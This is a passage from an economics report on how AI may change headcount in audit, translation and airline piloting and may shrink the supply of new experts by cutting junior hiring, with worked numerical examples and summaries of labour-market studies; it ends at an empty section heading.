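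*Audit market and competition developments* (2025), published by the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), reports that firms earned £1.47 billion in 2024 from auditing public interest entities, up 4 percent from 2023. These entities are mainly listed companies, banks and insurers. The average fee rose by 7 percent to £1 million, so the number of these audits fell by about 3 percent. Even if higher fees caused that whole fall, the elasticity of demand would be only about 0.4, and companies also stop being public interest entities for other reasons, such as takeovers.

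### Fewer auditors, lower fees or deeper audits

With the number of audits fixed, the effect of AI on headcount depends on how much work goes into each audit. Suppose an audit costs £100,000, of which £60,000 pays for auditors' time, and AI lets them do the same tests in half the time at no extra cost. The firm can keep the fee the same and take the £30,000 saved as profit, or cut the fee to £70,000. Either way, it needs only half as many auditors. To keep them all, it would have to do twice as much testing for the old fee.

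The number of auditors needed is the number of audits times the testing in each, divided by output per auditor. More thorough audits can raise demand for auditors, as extra sales do for workers in other professions. If output per auditor doubles and each audit includes 50% more testing, firms need three-quarters as many auditors for the same number of audits.

At least one client has obtained a lower fee. KPMG International, which coordinates the accounting firm's national partnerships, paid its auditor $357,000 for 2025, 14 percent less than for 2024. *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that KPMG argued AI had made the work cheaper and threatened to find another auditor. KPMG also argued that its books were simple and that the auditor already knew them well, so AI may explain only part of the cut. Few clients know the cost of an audit as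 well as KPMG does. A survey published in November 2025 found that average fees had risen in every European country but one.

Competition may not force large firms to pass on much of the saving. The FRC reports that the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) earn 98 percent of the audit fees paid by the 350 largest companies on the London Stock Exchange. Only 29 of those companies changed auditor in 2024, and all moved from one Big Four firm to another.

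Firms have begun to cut auditors, although AI is only one possible reason. Bloomberg Law's *KPMG to Cut 10% of US Audit Partners to Reshape Practice* (2026) reports that KPMG's US firm made these cuts while its audit business was growing and bringing in nearly $4 billion a year. KPMG said it was matching its team to "the power of our audit platform", but it also had more audit partners than its rivals.

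KPMG told nearly 600 UK audit staff in March 2026 that their jobs were at risk, and expected up to 440 to leave, according to Bloomberg Law's *KPMG Set to Shed Hundreds of Auditors as Attrition Remains Low* (2026). That is about 6 percent of the division. The firm attributed the cuts to fewer resignations than usual. Business Recorder's *KPMG says to cut jobs in UK auditing division* (2026) adds that the cuts mainly affect assistant managers who have already qualified as accountants. They can check a trainee's work or an AI system's, so losing them immediately reduces the number of expert overseers.

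The evidence for deeper audits is weaker. KPMG expects better quality to be AI's main effect on auditing, but the FRC's inspections do not yet show a general improvement. The FRC inspected 116 audits for its 2026 review, and 79 percent needed no more than limited improvements, the same share as the year before, according to CPIA's *Audit quality remains strong in 2026* (2026). Fewer audits had serious deficiencies. But inspectors judge whether an audit meets the required standard, so they could miss extra testing in audits that already met it.

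In 2025, the firms had little evidence of their own about how automated tools affected audit quality. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) found that the six largest were still working out how to monitor this effect. Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI’s impact on audit quality* (2025) quotes the regulator's finding that there was "no formal monitoring" to quantify it.

Clients also have limited reason to ask for deeper audits. The company pays, but much of the benefit goes to investors and lenders, so managers may want no more testing than the regulator expects. Pressure to do more would have to come mostly from regulators. But Board Agenda's *Audits improve but need consistent execution* (2026) and a related article on the same site report that the UK government called off further audit reform in 2026 and that the FRC plans fewer inspections.

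Even a deeper audit may need fewer people. KPMG already uses AI to scan millions of transactions for unusual ones. Suppose auditors used to spend 50 hours testing 200 invoices by hand, at 15 minutes each. AI now scans a million invoices and flags one in a thousand. Investigating all 1,000 flagged invoices would take 250 hours. If the firm makes the system less sensitive, so that it flags only 100, the work would take 25 hours, even though the AI still scans every invoice.

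Regulators can influence that choice, and the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) leaves much of it to the firms. It permits less human review when a tool consistently does well in tests and staff know how to use it. It also allows a higher risk of faulty AI output if the new procedure lowers the overall risk of a wrong audit opinion. This could happen when AI examines every transaction instead of a sample, even if its evidence on each one is less conclusive.

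The policy makes sense for any single audit, but if every firm follows it, auditors will do less of the detailed work they learn from. The FRC mentions the erosion of human expertise as a possible risk but leaves it out of the guidance, which covers only risks to the quality of individual audits.

Suppose output per auditor rises by half over ten years and the number of audits stays the same. Headcount falls to 67% of its current level if the amount of testing does not change, and to 80% if each audit includes a fifth more testing. Testing would have to rise by half to keep every auditor employed. Flat inspection results and the recent job cuts make that unlikely without new requirements.

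### Who is entering accountancy

The Big Four hired 6,500 graduates and apprentices in the UK in 2023 and 5,400 in 2025, a fall of 17 percent, according to Oman Observer's *Accountancy firms cull 1,100 graduate positions* (2025). These figures include future consultants, and weak demand for business advice caused much of the fall, so the intake of trainee auditors may have fallen less.

PwC's leaders give different impressions of the role of AI. The firm's UK intake stayed at about 1,300 in 2026. Its UK chief executive, Marco Amitrano, blames the economy for the slow hiring and rejects the idea that AI is reducing it (Harris-Davison, 2026, *PwC chief*). In the United States, PwC's chief executive says the firm is hiring fewer junior accountants and consultants and more data scientists (Stan, 2026, *PwC is hiring fewer consultants as AI reshapes the job*). All of the Big Four accounting firms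 have recently overhauled their graduate training or are doing so, partly because AI can do many of the tasks trainees used to do, according to Ward-Brennan (2026, *How AI is forcing the Big Four to rethink graduate training*).

A large number of accounting students does not guarantee a supply of auditors. The FRC's *Key Facts and Trends in the Accountancy Profession 2025* counts nearly 116,000 students in the UK and Ireland at the bodies that can award the audit qualification, up from nearly 113,000 a year earlier. But only about 1,800 people received that qualification in 2024, down from 1,900. Most accountants go into work other than audit. The number of registered audit firms fell by a quarter between 2020 and 2024, to 3,760. This need not mean fewer auditors, since firms can merge and small practices can give up auditing.

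In the United States, the number of new candidates for the certified public accountant (CPA) exam averaged about 35,400 a year in 2023 and 2024, higher than in any of the three years before. A popular comparison gives a less hopeful picture. According to CFO.com's *Is accounting’s effort to revive the CPA credential and its value too little, too late?*, the number fell from 48,004 in 2016 to 28,082 in 2024. But people rush to sit the exam before its format changes, as it did in 2017 and 2024, so this compares a peak with the slump after another peak.

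Exam and enrolment numbers have since risen. WICPA's *Student enrollment in accounting continues to rise, data shows* (2026) reports that more people took the exam for the first time in 2025, and more passed it. Enrolment in four-year accounting programmes rose by 8.9 percent in spring 2026, the third yearly increase. The number of graduates was still falling in 2023–24, when universities awarded 55,152 accounting degrees, 6.6 percent fewer than the year before, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *The accounting graduate pipeline*.

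In a survey by the American Institute of CPAs, three-quarters of the firms that had hired accounting graduates in 2024 planned to hire at least as many in 2025. But too few firms responded for the institute to estimate national hiring, as it explains in *Supply of Accounting Graduates Continues to Contract* (2025).

### More translated text, fewer translators

Translation has become far more common without creating much work for translators. In 2016 Google said that its free Google Translate service handled more than 100 billion words a day. Matching that would take 40 million people translating 2,500 words a day each. Most of this text would never have gone to a professional, so the volume shows how much people will translate when the price is zero rather than how many jobs were lost.

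By contrast, the translation and interpreting workforce almost stopped growing in about 2010, when Google Translate was becoming popular, according to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*. Translators' pay peaked relative to the average at about the same time and then declined. With more recent AI, the number of translators has begun to fall.

Other changes since 2010 could have caused the slowdown, so Llanos-Paredes and Frey, two researchers at Oxford, compared 695 local labour markets in the United States. They found that translators' employment did worse where people used Google Translate more. Such places may differ in other ways, such as in how many immigrants live there, so they checked the result with an instrumental variable. This is a factor that should influence the use of Google Translate without affecting translators' jobs in any other way.

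Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025) reports estimates that a slight increase in the use of Google Translate was associated with a 0.71 percent drop in the growth of translators' jobs, and that the total effect was about 28,000 fewer positions. Because the effect was on growth, many of the missing positions were probably jobs that employers never created.

The study also found that employers in other industries needed fewer people who speak a foreign language. This matters for checking because a bilingual sales assistant or nurse can notice a bad translation without being a translator. A company that no longer employs anyone who reads Spanish can judge its Spanish website only by asking an outsider or another machine.

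Freelance websites record individual jobs, which makes changes easier to date. Google Translate's rollout reached different language pairs at different times. Yilmaz and colleagues used those differences in a study reviewed by Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, and found that routine translation jobs fell by 13 to 20 percent for the pairs it reached. *AI and Jobs: Has the Inflection Point Arrived?* (Qiao and colleagues, 2023) compared translators with similar freelancers in construction design before and after the release of ChatGPT. In its matched sample of 2,276 workers, the number of translation jobs each translator accepted fell by 9 percent on average.

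These estimates may overstate the effect on the whole profession, since clients on such websites often order small jobs that software can easily take over. They may also understate the effect of current AI, because both studies covered much weaker versions. *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement* (2023), from the labour-market data company Lightcast, reported that translation apps had not reduced job postings for language professionals. Postings omit most freelance work, so this finding and the estimates can both be right.

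### Why cheaper translation did not save the jobs

Demand for translated text is very elastic, but readers accept a machine's version of most routine text. Suppose clients pay people to translate 100 million words a year, and AI makes translation so cheap that clients want ten times as much, or 1 billion words. They have translators correct the machine's draft for 5 percent of it, or 50 million words. Each translator can correct 2.5 times as many words a day as they could translate from scratch, so the work takes a fifth as many translators as before. To keep all the original translators employed, clients would have to send them a quarter of the text.

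The share of text that people check matters more than the price. That share could rise if readers notice more errors or companies become liable for them, but better AI gives clients a reason to lower it.

The language industry has also created other jobs, such as choosing translation systems and deciding where to use them. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) describes employment in these technical roles as quite healthy. It also notes that translation platforms are trying to automate assigning and evaluating work. Translators who only correct drafts on these platforms may have little control over how much time they spend on each one.

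Medical, legal and court translation is different because an error can harm someone's health or lead to their wrongful detention. In 2024 the US health department adopted a rule that requires a qualified human translator to review machine translations of critical medical text. European Union law gives criminal suspects the right to an interpreter and to translations of essential documents. The amount of this work depends on how many patients and defendants need it, so lower prices add little demand, except where hospitals or courts had been leaving people without translation or interpreting.

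Where the law requires a human translator, AI cannot take over the whole job, but it can still reduce headcount by making each translator faster. Interpreters who work with live witnesses or patients gain less speed from AI drafts. Statistics that combine interpreters with translators, as the Financial Times figures do, may therefore understate the fall in written translation.

For a ten-year forecast, suppose four-fifths of translators' current work is routine and the rest requires a qualified person. Routine work shrinks to a fifth of its current size, as in the example, and output per translator in the protected work rises by half. Total headcount then falls to about 0.3 of its current level, or about 0.45 if clients send 10 percent of routine text to people instead of 5. Under these assumed shares, protected work alone would not keep the profession near its current size.

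### Jobs with minimum crews

Large airliners must have two pilots, however capable the autopilot is. Software that helps each pilot do more does not let an airline put fewer than two on a flight. Headcount in such jobs depends on the number of flights, the crew required for each and the number of people needed to cover one post.

American rules require at least four licensed operators on every shift at a nuclear plant with a single running reactor. A week has 168 hours, and after training and leave each operator might be available for 34 of them, so filling one post takes about five people and the plant needs 20. AI that halves the operators' workload does not change this number, though a second reactor or a new rule would.

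In 2021 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved a plan by the reactor developer NuScale to use a smaller crew for its new design, with three people running up to 12 small reactors from one control room. Existing plants keep their crews, so the change limits future hiring without causing layoffs.

Air traffic control has two such limits. Each sector of airspace often has two controllers, and it can take only so many aircraft at once. Suppose 300 aircraft are in the air and each sector can handle 15, so that 20 sectors need 40 controllers. If AI tools let the authorities raise the limit to 20 aircraft per sector, 15 sectors and 30 controllers are enough. Headcount falls by a quarter although every sector still has two controllers, so a forecast based only on the crew rule would miss the drop.

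Many airliners used to carry a flight engineer as well as two pilots. In 1981 an American presidential task force concluded that two people could safely fly the new generation of jets. The crew requirement for those jets changed in one step, but flight engineers kept working on older aircraft until airlines retired the planes.

### Proposals for smaller flight crews

The current proposals would start with long flights, which carry extra pilots so that the crew can take turns to rest. The aircraft makers Airbus and Dassault asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to let one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rests, with both in the cockpit for take-off and landing. In February 2023, Reuters' *European regulator rules out single-pilot flying by 2030* reported that EASA might allow this as early as 2027. Airlines hoped this would ease a shortage of pilots, since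 they would no longer need relief pilots.

EASA has since become much more cautious. In January 2025 it moved its decision on reduced-crew operations from 2027 to 2030, as Goytia (2025) reports in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*. That June it published research that concluded that current cockpits could not be flown as safely with one pilot at the controls as with two. The pilot might fall ill or fall asleep, and nobody would be there to catch a mistake, according to AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025).

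EASA made the question part of its work on "smart cockpits" instead of starting to write new rules. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* lists the systems the agency wants to see first, including ways to monitor a pilot's health and manage workload, and automatic backups for several safety functions. Even if EASA approved the change, the International Civil Aviation Organization, airlines and pilots' unions would also have to consent, as AviTrader (2023) noted.

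The second pilot is an expert who already checks both the other pilot and the automation. Removing that pilot would save an airline money but eliminate those checks. The minimum crew rule therefore preserves checking capacity as well as jobs. It cannot by itself keep the crew's manual flying skills from fading.

Suppose an airline has 3,000 pilots, with 2,000 on short flights that carry two and 1,000 on long flights that carry three. If traffic grows by 3 percent a year for ten years and the crew rules stay the same, the airline will need 1.34 times as many pilots as it has now. If long flights no longer need a third pilot, it will need 1.19 times as many. If short flights could also operate with a single pilot, it would need 0.75 times as many.

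Cheaper tickets would not add enough flights to offset such a cut in pilots. If pilots account for 10 percent of the cost of a long flight, removing one of three lowers the cost by about 3 percent. At an elasticity of 1.5, passengers would then buy only about 5 percent more flights, while each flight would need a third fewer pilots.

The table compares the forecasts for the three fields, assuming that output per auditor rises by half, AI changes translation as in the example above, and air traffic grows by 3 percent a year.

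| Field | What fixes demand | Headcount after ten years, as a multiple of today's | What would overturn the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory audit | The law requires one audit a year from each company above a certain size | 0.67 to 0.80 | Regulators require much more testing by people, or lawmakers change which companies need an audit |
| Translation | Software meets most routine needs, and the number of patients and court cases sets much of the rest | 0.3 to 0.45 | Clients pay people to check much more machine output, or hospitals and courts may use it without human review |
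| Airline pilots | Safety rules set the crew for each flight | 1.34, or 1.19 without relief pilots on long flights | Regulators allow a single pilot on short flights, or air traffic stops growing |

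## Forecasting the supply of new experts

A profession can add posts for experts while it trains fewer people, because AI may mainly take over the work that beginners do.

Suppose a batch of contracts takes 10 hours of senior lawyers' time and 30 hours of juniors' time, and a senior hour costs three times as much as a junior hour. AI then does two-thirds of the juniors' work at almost no cost, leaving them with 10 hours. If labour is the only cost and buyers get the whole saving, the price falls by a third. The table shows the number of lawyers afterwards as a multiple of the old number.

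| | ε = 0 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior lawyers | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.25 | 3.38 |
| Junior lawyers | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.13 |
| All lawyers | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.13 | 1.69 |

Total headcount grows once the elasticity passes 1.7, but the number of juniors grows only above 2.7. At an elasticity of 2, the profession grows by an eighth and needs more than twice as many senior lawyers, but it loses a quarter of its junior posts. Today's juniors can fill some of the senior posts, but fewer people are training to follow them.

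### A cut in intake takes years to show

Suppose a profession has 10,000 experts. Each year 4 percent of them leave and 400 people qualify, so the total stays the same. Training takes eight years. Employers then cut the number of beginners they hire each year from 400 to 240.

For eight years the number of experts does not change, because everyone who qualifies in that time started before the cut. From then on, only 240 people qualify each year. After n years of these smaller cohorts, the number of experts is

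6,000 + 4,000 × 0.96ⁿ

The profession shrinks toward 6,000 experts, because at that size the 4 percent who leave would number 240, again matching arrivals. The decline is slow, with about 8,450 experts remaining after 20 years and 7,080 after 40.

If employers restore the old intake in year 10, the first of the larger cohorts qualifies in year 18. By then the number of experts has fallen to 8,660, and it recovers only to 9,450 by year 40. To return to 10,000 by year 28, employers would have to take on about 506 beginners a year from year 10, more than twice the reduced intake, with fewer experts available to teach them.

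Whether the cut does any harm depends on how many experts the profession will need. The table compares the number of experts with the number of posts if the headcount forecast rises or falls by 1 percent a year.

| Year | Experts if the cut is permanent | Experts if intake recovers in year 10 | Posts if the need grows 1% a year | Posts if the need shrinks 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,830 | 9,230 |
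| 20 | 8,450 | 8,760 | 12,200 | 8,180 |
| 40 | 7,080 | 9,450 | 14,890 | 6,690 |

The cut is about the right size for the shrinking profession. In the growing one, it leaves only 8 percent of posts empty after eight years, but nearly a third by year 20 and more than half by year 40. By the time the shortage reaches 8 percent, employers have already made eight years of decisions about intake, and they could easily take it for an ordinary hiring problem.

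The number of experts can rise for a while after the cut. If experts put off retirement and only 3 percent leave each year, there are 10,720 of them in year 8, and their number then falls to 9,890 by year 20. The decline appears much earlier among trainees, whose number falls from 3,200 to 1,920 over the first eight years if nobody drops out. Job figures that combine trainees and experts would show a drop of only 4 percent over the same eight years.

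A constant rate of departures is a simplification. If everyone instead works for exactly 25 years, 400 people leave each year even as the profession shrinks, which leaves 8,080 experts in year 20 and 6,000 by year 33. A profession with many people close to retirement could shrink even faster.

### Junior jobs since 2022

The payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little change in total employment but a large change among the youngest workers. It follows a fixed set of American firms with between 3.5 and 5 million employees. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Older workers show no comparable gap.

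The gap has widened since the study's first version in August 2025, when the same measure was 15 percent. That version became known for a figure of 13 percent, which came from a different calculation that removed changes affecting a whole firm.

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) compares firms instead of occupations, using LinkedIn résumés and job postings from more than 280,000 American firms. A firm counts as an adopter if it has advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work, as 10,433 firms had by March 2025. Junior employment followed parallel trends at adopters and other firms from 2015 to 2022, then fell by about 9 percent at adopters relative to the others within six quarters. Senior employment at adopters continued on its earlier trend.

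Their data also show that the juniors lost tasks that AI can do. After 2023, adopters became less likely to list these tasks in advertisements for junior posts, but made no similar change to advertisements for senior posts.

The Banque de France's *Generative AI*, published in October 2026, reports that permanent hires of young people in France have fallen most in the occupations most exposed to AI, meaning those where AI can most easily do or assist with the work. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* gives the figures from the underlying study, which uses administrative records up to March 2026. Permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28 percent in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5 percent in the least exposed. The most exposed occupations, which include translation and interpreting, now hire about 75,000 fewer young people a year on permanent contracts.

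Employers in France and Sweden have reduced junior posts mainly by hiring less, and young people already in work have become less likely to leave. In France, endings of permanent contracts fell by 23 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 6 percent in the least exposed. ProMarket, an economics publication, reports that in Sweden the drop in hires of people aged 22 to 25 was about four times as large as the change in departures. Swedish employers generally have to dismiss their newest staff first, but American employers, who have more freedom to dismiss people, also adjusted mainly through hiring.

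The French figures probably exaggerate the fall in new entrants. A 27-year-old who moves between firms counts as both a departure and a hire, so both numbers fall when people change jobs less often. Firms that use AI intensively also employ about as many people in total as other firms.

All these declines are smaller than the 40 percent cut in the example. If 19 percent fewer people qualified each year from year 8 onwards, the profession would have 9,260 experts in year 20 and 8,610 in year 40. These estimates are a rough guide at best, because the American figure covers employment across many occupations, some of which do not train experts, and employment of young people responds more slowly than hiring.

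### How much of the decline is due to AI

Interest rates do not explain the American gap well, although they are the most common rival explanation because they rose sharply just as ChatGPT appeared. The gap kept widening long after rates had peaked, and it hardly changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations that are equally sensitive to interest rates. Hosseini and Lichtinger also found no sign that junior jobs at adopting firms react differently to changes in monetary policy.

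Remote work may explain a little more. Dobson (2026), in *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?*, reports research suggesting that working from home gives employers less reason to hire young people. In the payroll data, accounting for remote work reduces the gap between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI from 18 percentage points to 15.

Education makes the largest difference. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates cuts the gap to 9 points. Also controlling for interest rates and remote work cuts it to 8 points, and the margin of error then includes zero. Graduates may be having a hard time for reasons unrelated to AI, but education could also be the route by which AI affects jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) explain in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that AI is particularly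 good at applying written knowledge that people learn from textbooks. In that case, controlling for education would remove part of AI's effect. A similar gap exists among jobs that don't require a degree, which suggests that education isn't the whole explanation.

The same researchers give other reasons for caution. Employment in exposed and unexposed occupations had already diverged during the pandemic, although the gap had returned to roughly its earlier level by November 2022. The decline is also larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. They call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect. They find, however, that the losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them, which would not be expected if interest rates or remote work had caused the losses.

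Statistics Canada was more sceptical. Its study found little evidence that AI is to blame for a decline in youth hiring, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Head Topics, another news site, reported that youth hiring had also fallen in Canadian jobs with little exposure to AI. Hiring fell in the least exposed French occupations too, so something besides AI is probably holding back young workers in both countries. But that doesn't explain why hiring fell much more in France's exposed occupations.

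The speed of the American decline is also puzzling, because junior employment at adopting firms began to fall in early 2023, when few of them could have automated much work. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon. If those firms overestimated AI, junior hiring could recover. Hosseini and Lichtinger's comparison also doesn't measure how many junior jobs the whole economy has lost, because people the adopters turned away may have found work at other firms.

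The cause of the decline matters to a forecast of expert numbers mainly because it affects how long the decline will last. High interest rates eventually fall, but AI keeps improving, so a decline caused by AI could last longer. Whatever the cause, if fewer people train now, there will be fewer experts later. In the profession of 10,000, a 40 percent cut that lasted only three years would mean 480 fewer newly qualified experts.

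### Whether elastic demand protects junior jobs

None of these studies compares professions with elastic and fixed demand in its main results. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention that elasticity matters, but they group occupations by exposure to AI and by how people use it. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), by DG Trésor, the economics department of the French finance ministry, concludes that it is too early to tell whether jobs lost to automation will outweigh extra demand for labour.

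Aghion, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand*, found that French firms' sales and employment rose after they adopted AI. Employment grew with some uses, such as computer security, and shrank with others, such as administration. The data predate generative AI, and the growing firms may have taken customers from their rivals.

A direct test would compare junior hiring in professions that are equally exposed to AI but differ in elasticity. If the extra orders in an elastic profession create junior work, its junior hiring should hold up better. Software gives some reason to doubt this, because the number of developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly a fifth even though total employment has held up. That pattern would fit the lawyers' example at an elasticity of around 2, although over-hiring before 2023 probably explains part of the fall.

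### Why employers may train too few people

Beginners usually pay for part of their training by accepting wages below the value of their work. AI can make that work less valuable. Suppose a trainee costs a law firm £50,000 a year in pay and £20,000 in a senior lawyer's time, and writes drafts worth £70,000, so the firm breaks even. If AI can produce much of the same material, reducing the drafts' value to £30,000, the firm loses £40,000 a year.

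The firm might accept that loss if it could count on keeping the lawyer once trained, but the lawyer can leave for a rival. The trainee might accept pay of £10,000 for higher earnings later. But few people can live on that, and a bank has little reason to lend the difference, because it cannot repossess a skill if the borrower stops paying.

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models this problem. People live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Novices learn tacit knowledge, the practical skill that nobody can fully write down, by working beside an expert, and they become as skilled as that expert. All novices want to work for the best experts and will accept lower pay to do so. But they have no savings and cannot borrow, so their pay cannot fall below zero. The best experts therefore have more applicants than places.

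When machines take over more of the routine work, each project needs fewer novices. Top experts let some of them go, and weaker experts who could not previously afford novices hire them. Output rises at once, because machines do the routine work better and more experts are producing. But although every novice still has a job, more of them learn from weaker experts, and the economy can grow more slowly from then on.

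Suppose 1,000 beginners are in training, with 400 working for 100 top experts, four to each, and the other 600 working for weaker experts. Top experts find 90 percent of the errors in a document, weaker experts find 70 percent, and beginners become as good as their teachers. The next generation will then find 78 percent of errors on average. If AI reduces the number of beginners each top expert needs to two, 200 beginners move to weaker experts and the average falls to 74 percent. Employment figures would not show this loss, because the number of junior jobs stays the same.

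Top experts in the model do not fully account for what their novices will earn later, because the novices cannot pay them for it. So using a machine can make sense for each expert and still leave society worse off over time.

The same model also allows for the opposite result, because automation can reduce the time an expert spends supervising each project and let the expert run more projects. If each top expert in the example runs three projects with two beginners on each, 600 beginners learn from top experts instead of 400, and the next generation finds 82 percent of errors. New kinds of work that require many beginners would have a similar effect.

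Ide thinks the early evidence fits the pessimistic case better. Current AI may save experts too little time, or each expert may be able to pay attention to only so many people. But the evidence Ide cites shows weaker junior employment in exposed occupations and doesn't measure who teaches whom. The evidence that graduates are taking jobs at smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them is only anecdotal. Studies of other shocks give some indirect support, since starting work in a weak labour market can lead to worse first jobs and affect earnings for years.

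American pay data are consistent with the idea that beginners cannot secure positions by accepting lower pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that firms have adjusted the number of young workers they employ, not those workers' base pay. This is weak support, because pay is slow to fall for many other reasons.

Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo (2025) study when AI leaves an apprenticeship worthwhile for both a single expert and a single novice. Ide's model adds competition for places, which affects who gets the best teachers. Afrouzi and colleagues (2026), according to Ide, model how automation and new tasks affect what workers learn on the job and how they become managers. Their work concerns the later step from junior to senior, which can also fail if junior jobs survive but teach less.

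Friebel and colleagues (2026) model the ratio of juniors to seniors within a firm. An AI shock in their model leads to hiring freezes and then to swings in hiring before the firm stabilizes. Such swings would be harmful in a profession with long training. If employers notice a shortage in year 18 and double their intake, none of those trainees will qualify until year 26, and by then the employers may have taken on too many.

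### The missing junior loop and the codifier's curse

Catalini and colleagues describe the loss of expertise with an equation for how experience builds up. Let X be a society's stock of experience, E the time people spend in education, W the time they spend on routine work, and P the time they spend practising on simulations. In these letters, which differ from the paper's, the equation is

change in X = k × E^γ × (W + f × P)^(1 − γ) − r × X

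The first part is the experience people gain, and the second is what they lose, at a rate r, as skills fade or go out of date. The parameter k sets how quickly people learn. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much a field depends on theory compared with practice. The fidelity f measures how much people learn from an hour of simulation compared with an hour of real work. It is 1 if they learn equally well from both and 0 if they learn nothing from the simulation.

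The "missing junior loop" occurs when AI becomes cheaper than junior staff and W falls towards zero. Experience is the product of education and practice, so people who get no practice gain no experience, however long they study. Catalini and colleagues argue that juniors who work beside experts learn which details matter and which they can ignore. Juniors who don't learn this cannot judge where an AI system is likely to be wrong.

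Suppose AI removes 80 percent of beginners' routine work and nothing replaces it. In a field that depends mostly on practice, with γ at 0.3, people gain experience at 32 percent of the old rate, and the stock of experts eventually falls to 32 percent of its old level. In a more theoretical field, with γ at 0.7, the stock falls to 62 percent.

Simulated practice can make up some of the loss. If beginners in the practical field replace each hour of lost work with an hour of simulation that teaches half as well, the stock of experts settles at 70 percent of its old level. Restoring it fully would take either simulations that teach as well as the real work or twice as many hours on the weaker ones. Someone would also have to pay for those hours, since a simulation produces nothing that a client will buy.

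The values here are invented. The equation also treats all routine work as equally useful practice, although a junior lawyer learns more from drafting a contract than from renumbering its clauses. If AI mostly takes over tasks that teach little, beginners could lose many hours of work without losing much experience. Ide's main model uses the same simplification, but an extension relaxes it.

In the "codifier's curse", existing experts turn what they know into training data for AI. In the paper's equation, the knowledge available to AI grows through research and through b × H, where H is the time experts spend on work such as checking and b is how efficiently AI systems capture that work. A lawyer who explains why a clause is dangerous may therefore help automate the detection of such clauses.

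Experts could protect their jobs if they all refused to share what they know. But few skills are unique to one person, so a lawyer who refuses to correct contracts for an AI company loses the fee to another lawyer. Catalini and colleagues compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

The equation probably overstates how fast this happens, because it counts a beginner's hour as adding as much data as a veteran's, and the thousandth correction of a mistake as adding as much as the first. Beginners' hours and repeated corrections should add less. The curse could still reduce the supply of new experts, because people may be reluctant to train for eight years if they expect AI to absorb the skill soon after they acquire it.

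Cao (2026) argues in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* that a shortage of experts could also reinforce itself. With fewer people able to evaluate work, each check costs more, and organisations stop checking when the cost exceeds the expected benefit. Cao expects this to reach even fields such as medicine, where checking is currently sound. The argument is about the long run, and no one has yet measured a field where a lack of juniors has led organisations to stop checking.

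### Whether fewer junior jobs must mean fewer experts

Fewer junior jobs lead to fewer experts only if the people who miss out would have become experts and have no other way to do so. Many juniors leave a profession before they qualify. Suppose firms hire 1,000 beginners a year and 400 of them eventually become experts. If firms hire only 600, the number who become experts falls to 240 if the share stays at 40%, but remains 400 if the share rises to two-thirds.

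Departures have fallen in France and the United States, so some improvement in retention is plausible. Hosseini and Lichtinger also found that promotions of juniors rose slightly at firms that adopted AI, but much less than hiring fell. But people may be staying because they cannot find another job, and they may leave once hiring recovers.

Longer schooling would help most in theoretical fields. In the equation from Catalini and colleagues, doubling the time in education fully offsets an 80 percent loss of routine work if γ is 0.7. If γ is 0.3, doubling it raises the stock only from 32 to 40 percent of its old level. Extra years of study also delay when people qualify and raise the cost of training for students or taxpayers.

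AI tutoring could shorten training by giving beginners more practice and quicker feedback. Catalini and colleagues expect simulations tailored to each learner to have this effect, but they do not test it. If AI tutoring cut a lawyer's training from eight years to five, the profession could respond to a shortage three years sooner.

Faster training alone would not offset a smaller intake. If 240 people qualify each year, the number of experts still approaches 6,000, regardless of how long each one trains. But shorter training makes each trainee cheaper. A law firm that loses £40,000 a year on a trainee loses £200,000 over five years instead of £320,000 over eight, so it may be willing to take on more trainees.

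Beginners could also start on harder tasks with AI's help, in place of the routine work they have lost. Hosseini and Lichtinger found no measurable shift of senior tasks into junior posts in job advertisements, but their data end in 2025, and employers may need longer to redesign jobs.

Recruiting from neighbouring fields is the quickest of these remedies where such fields exist. Suppose the profession of 10,000 notices in year 10 that its intake is too small, and starts to retrain 160 people a year from related work. If retraining takes two years, the decline stops in year 12 with about 9,400 experts left. If the profession raised its intake of beginners instead, the number would fall to 8,660 before recovering.

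Audit could probably recruit experienced people from other fields, since most qualified accountants work outside audit and already understand company accounts. Radiology has less room to do this, because doctors from other specialties still have to learn to read scans. Recruiting this way also leaves fewer people in the field they came from. If AI is reducing junior hiring in both fields, the total number of experienced people would be shrinking, and filling a shortage in one field would only create a shortage in the other.

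## Testing whether the remaining experts can still find errors

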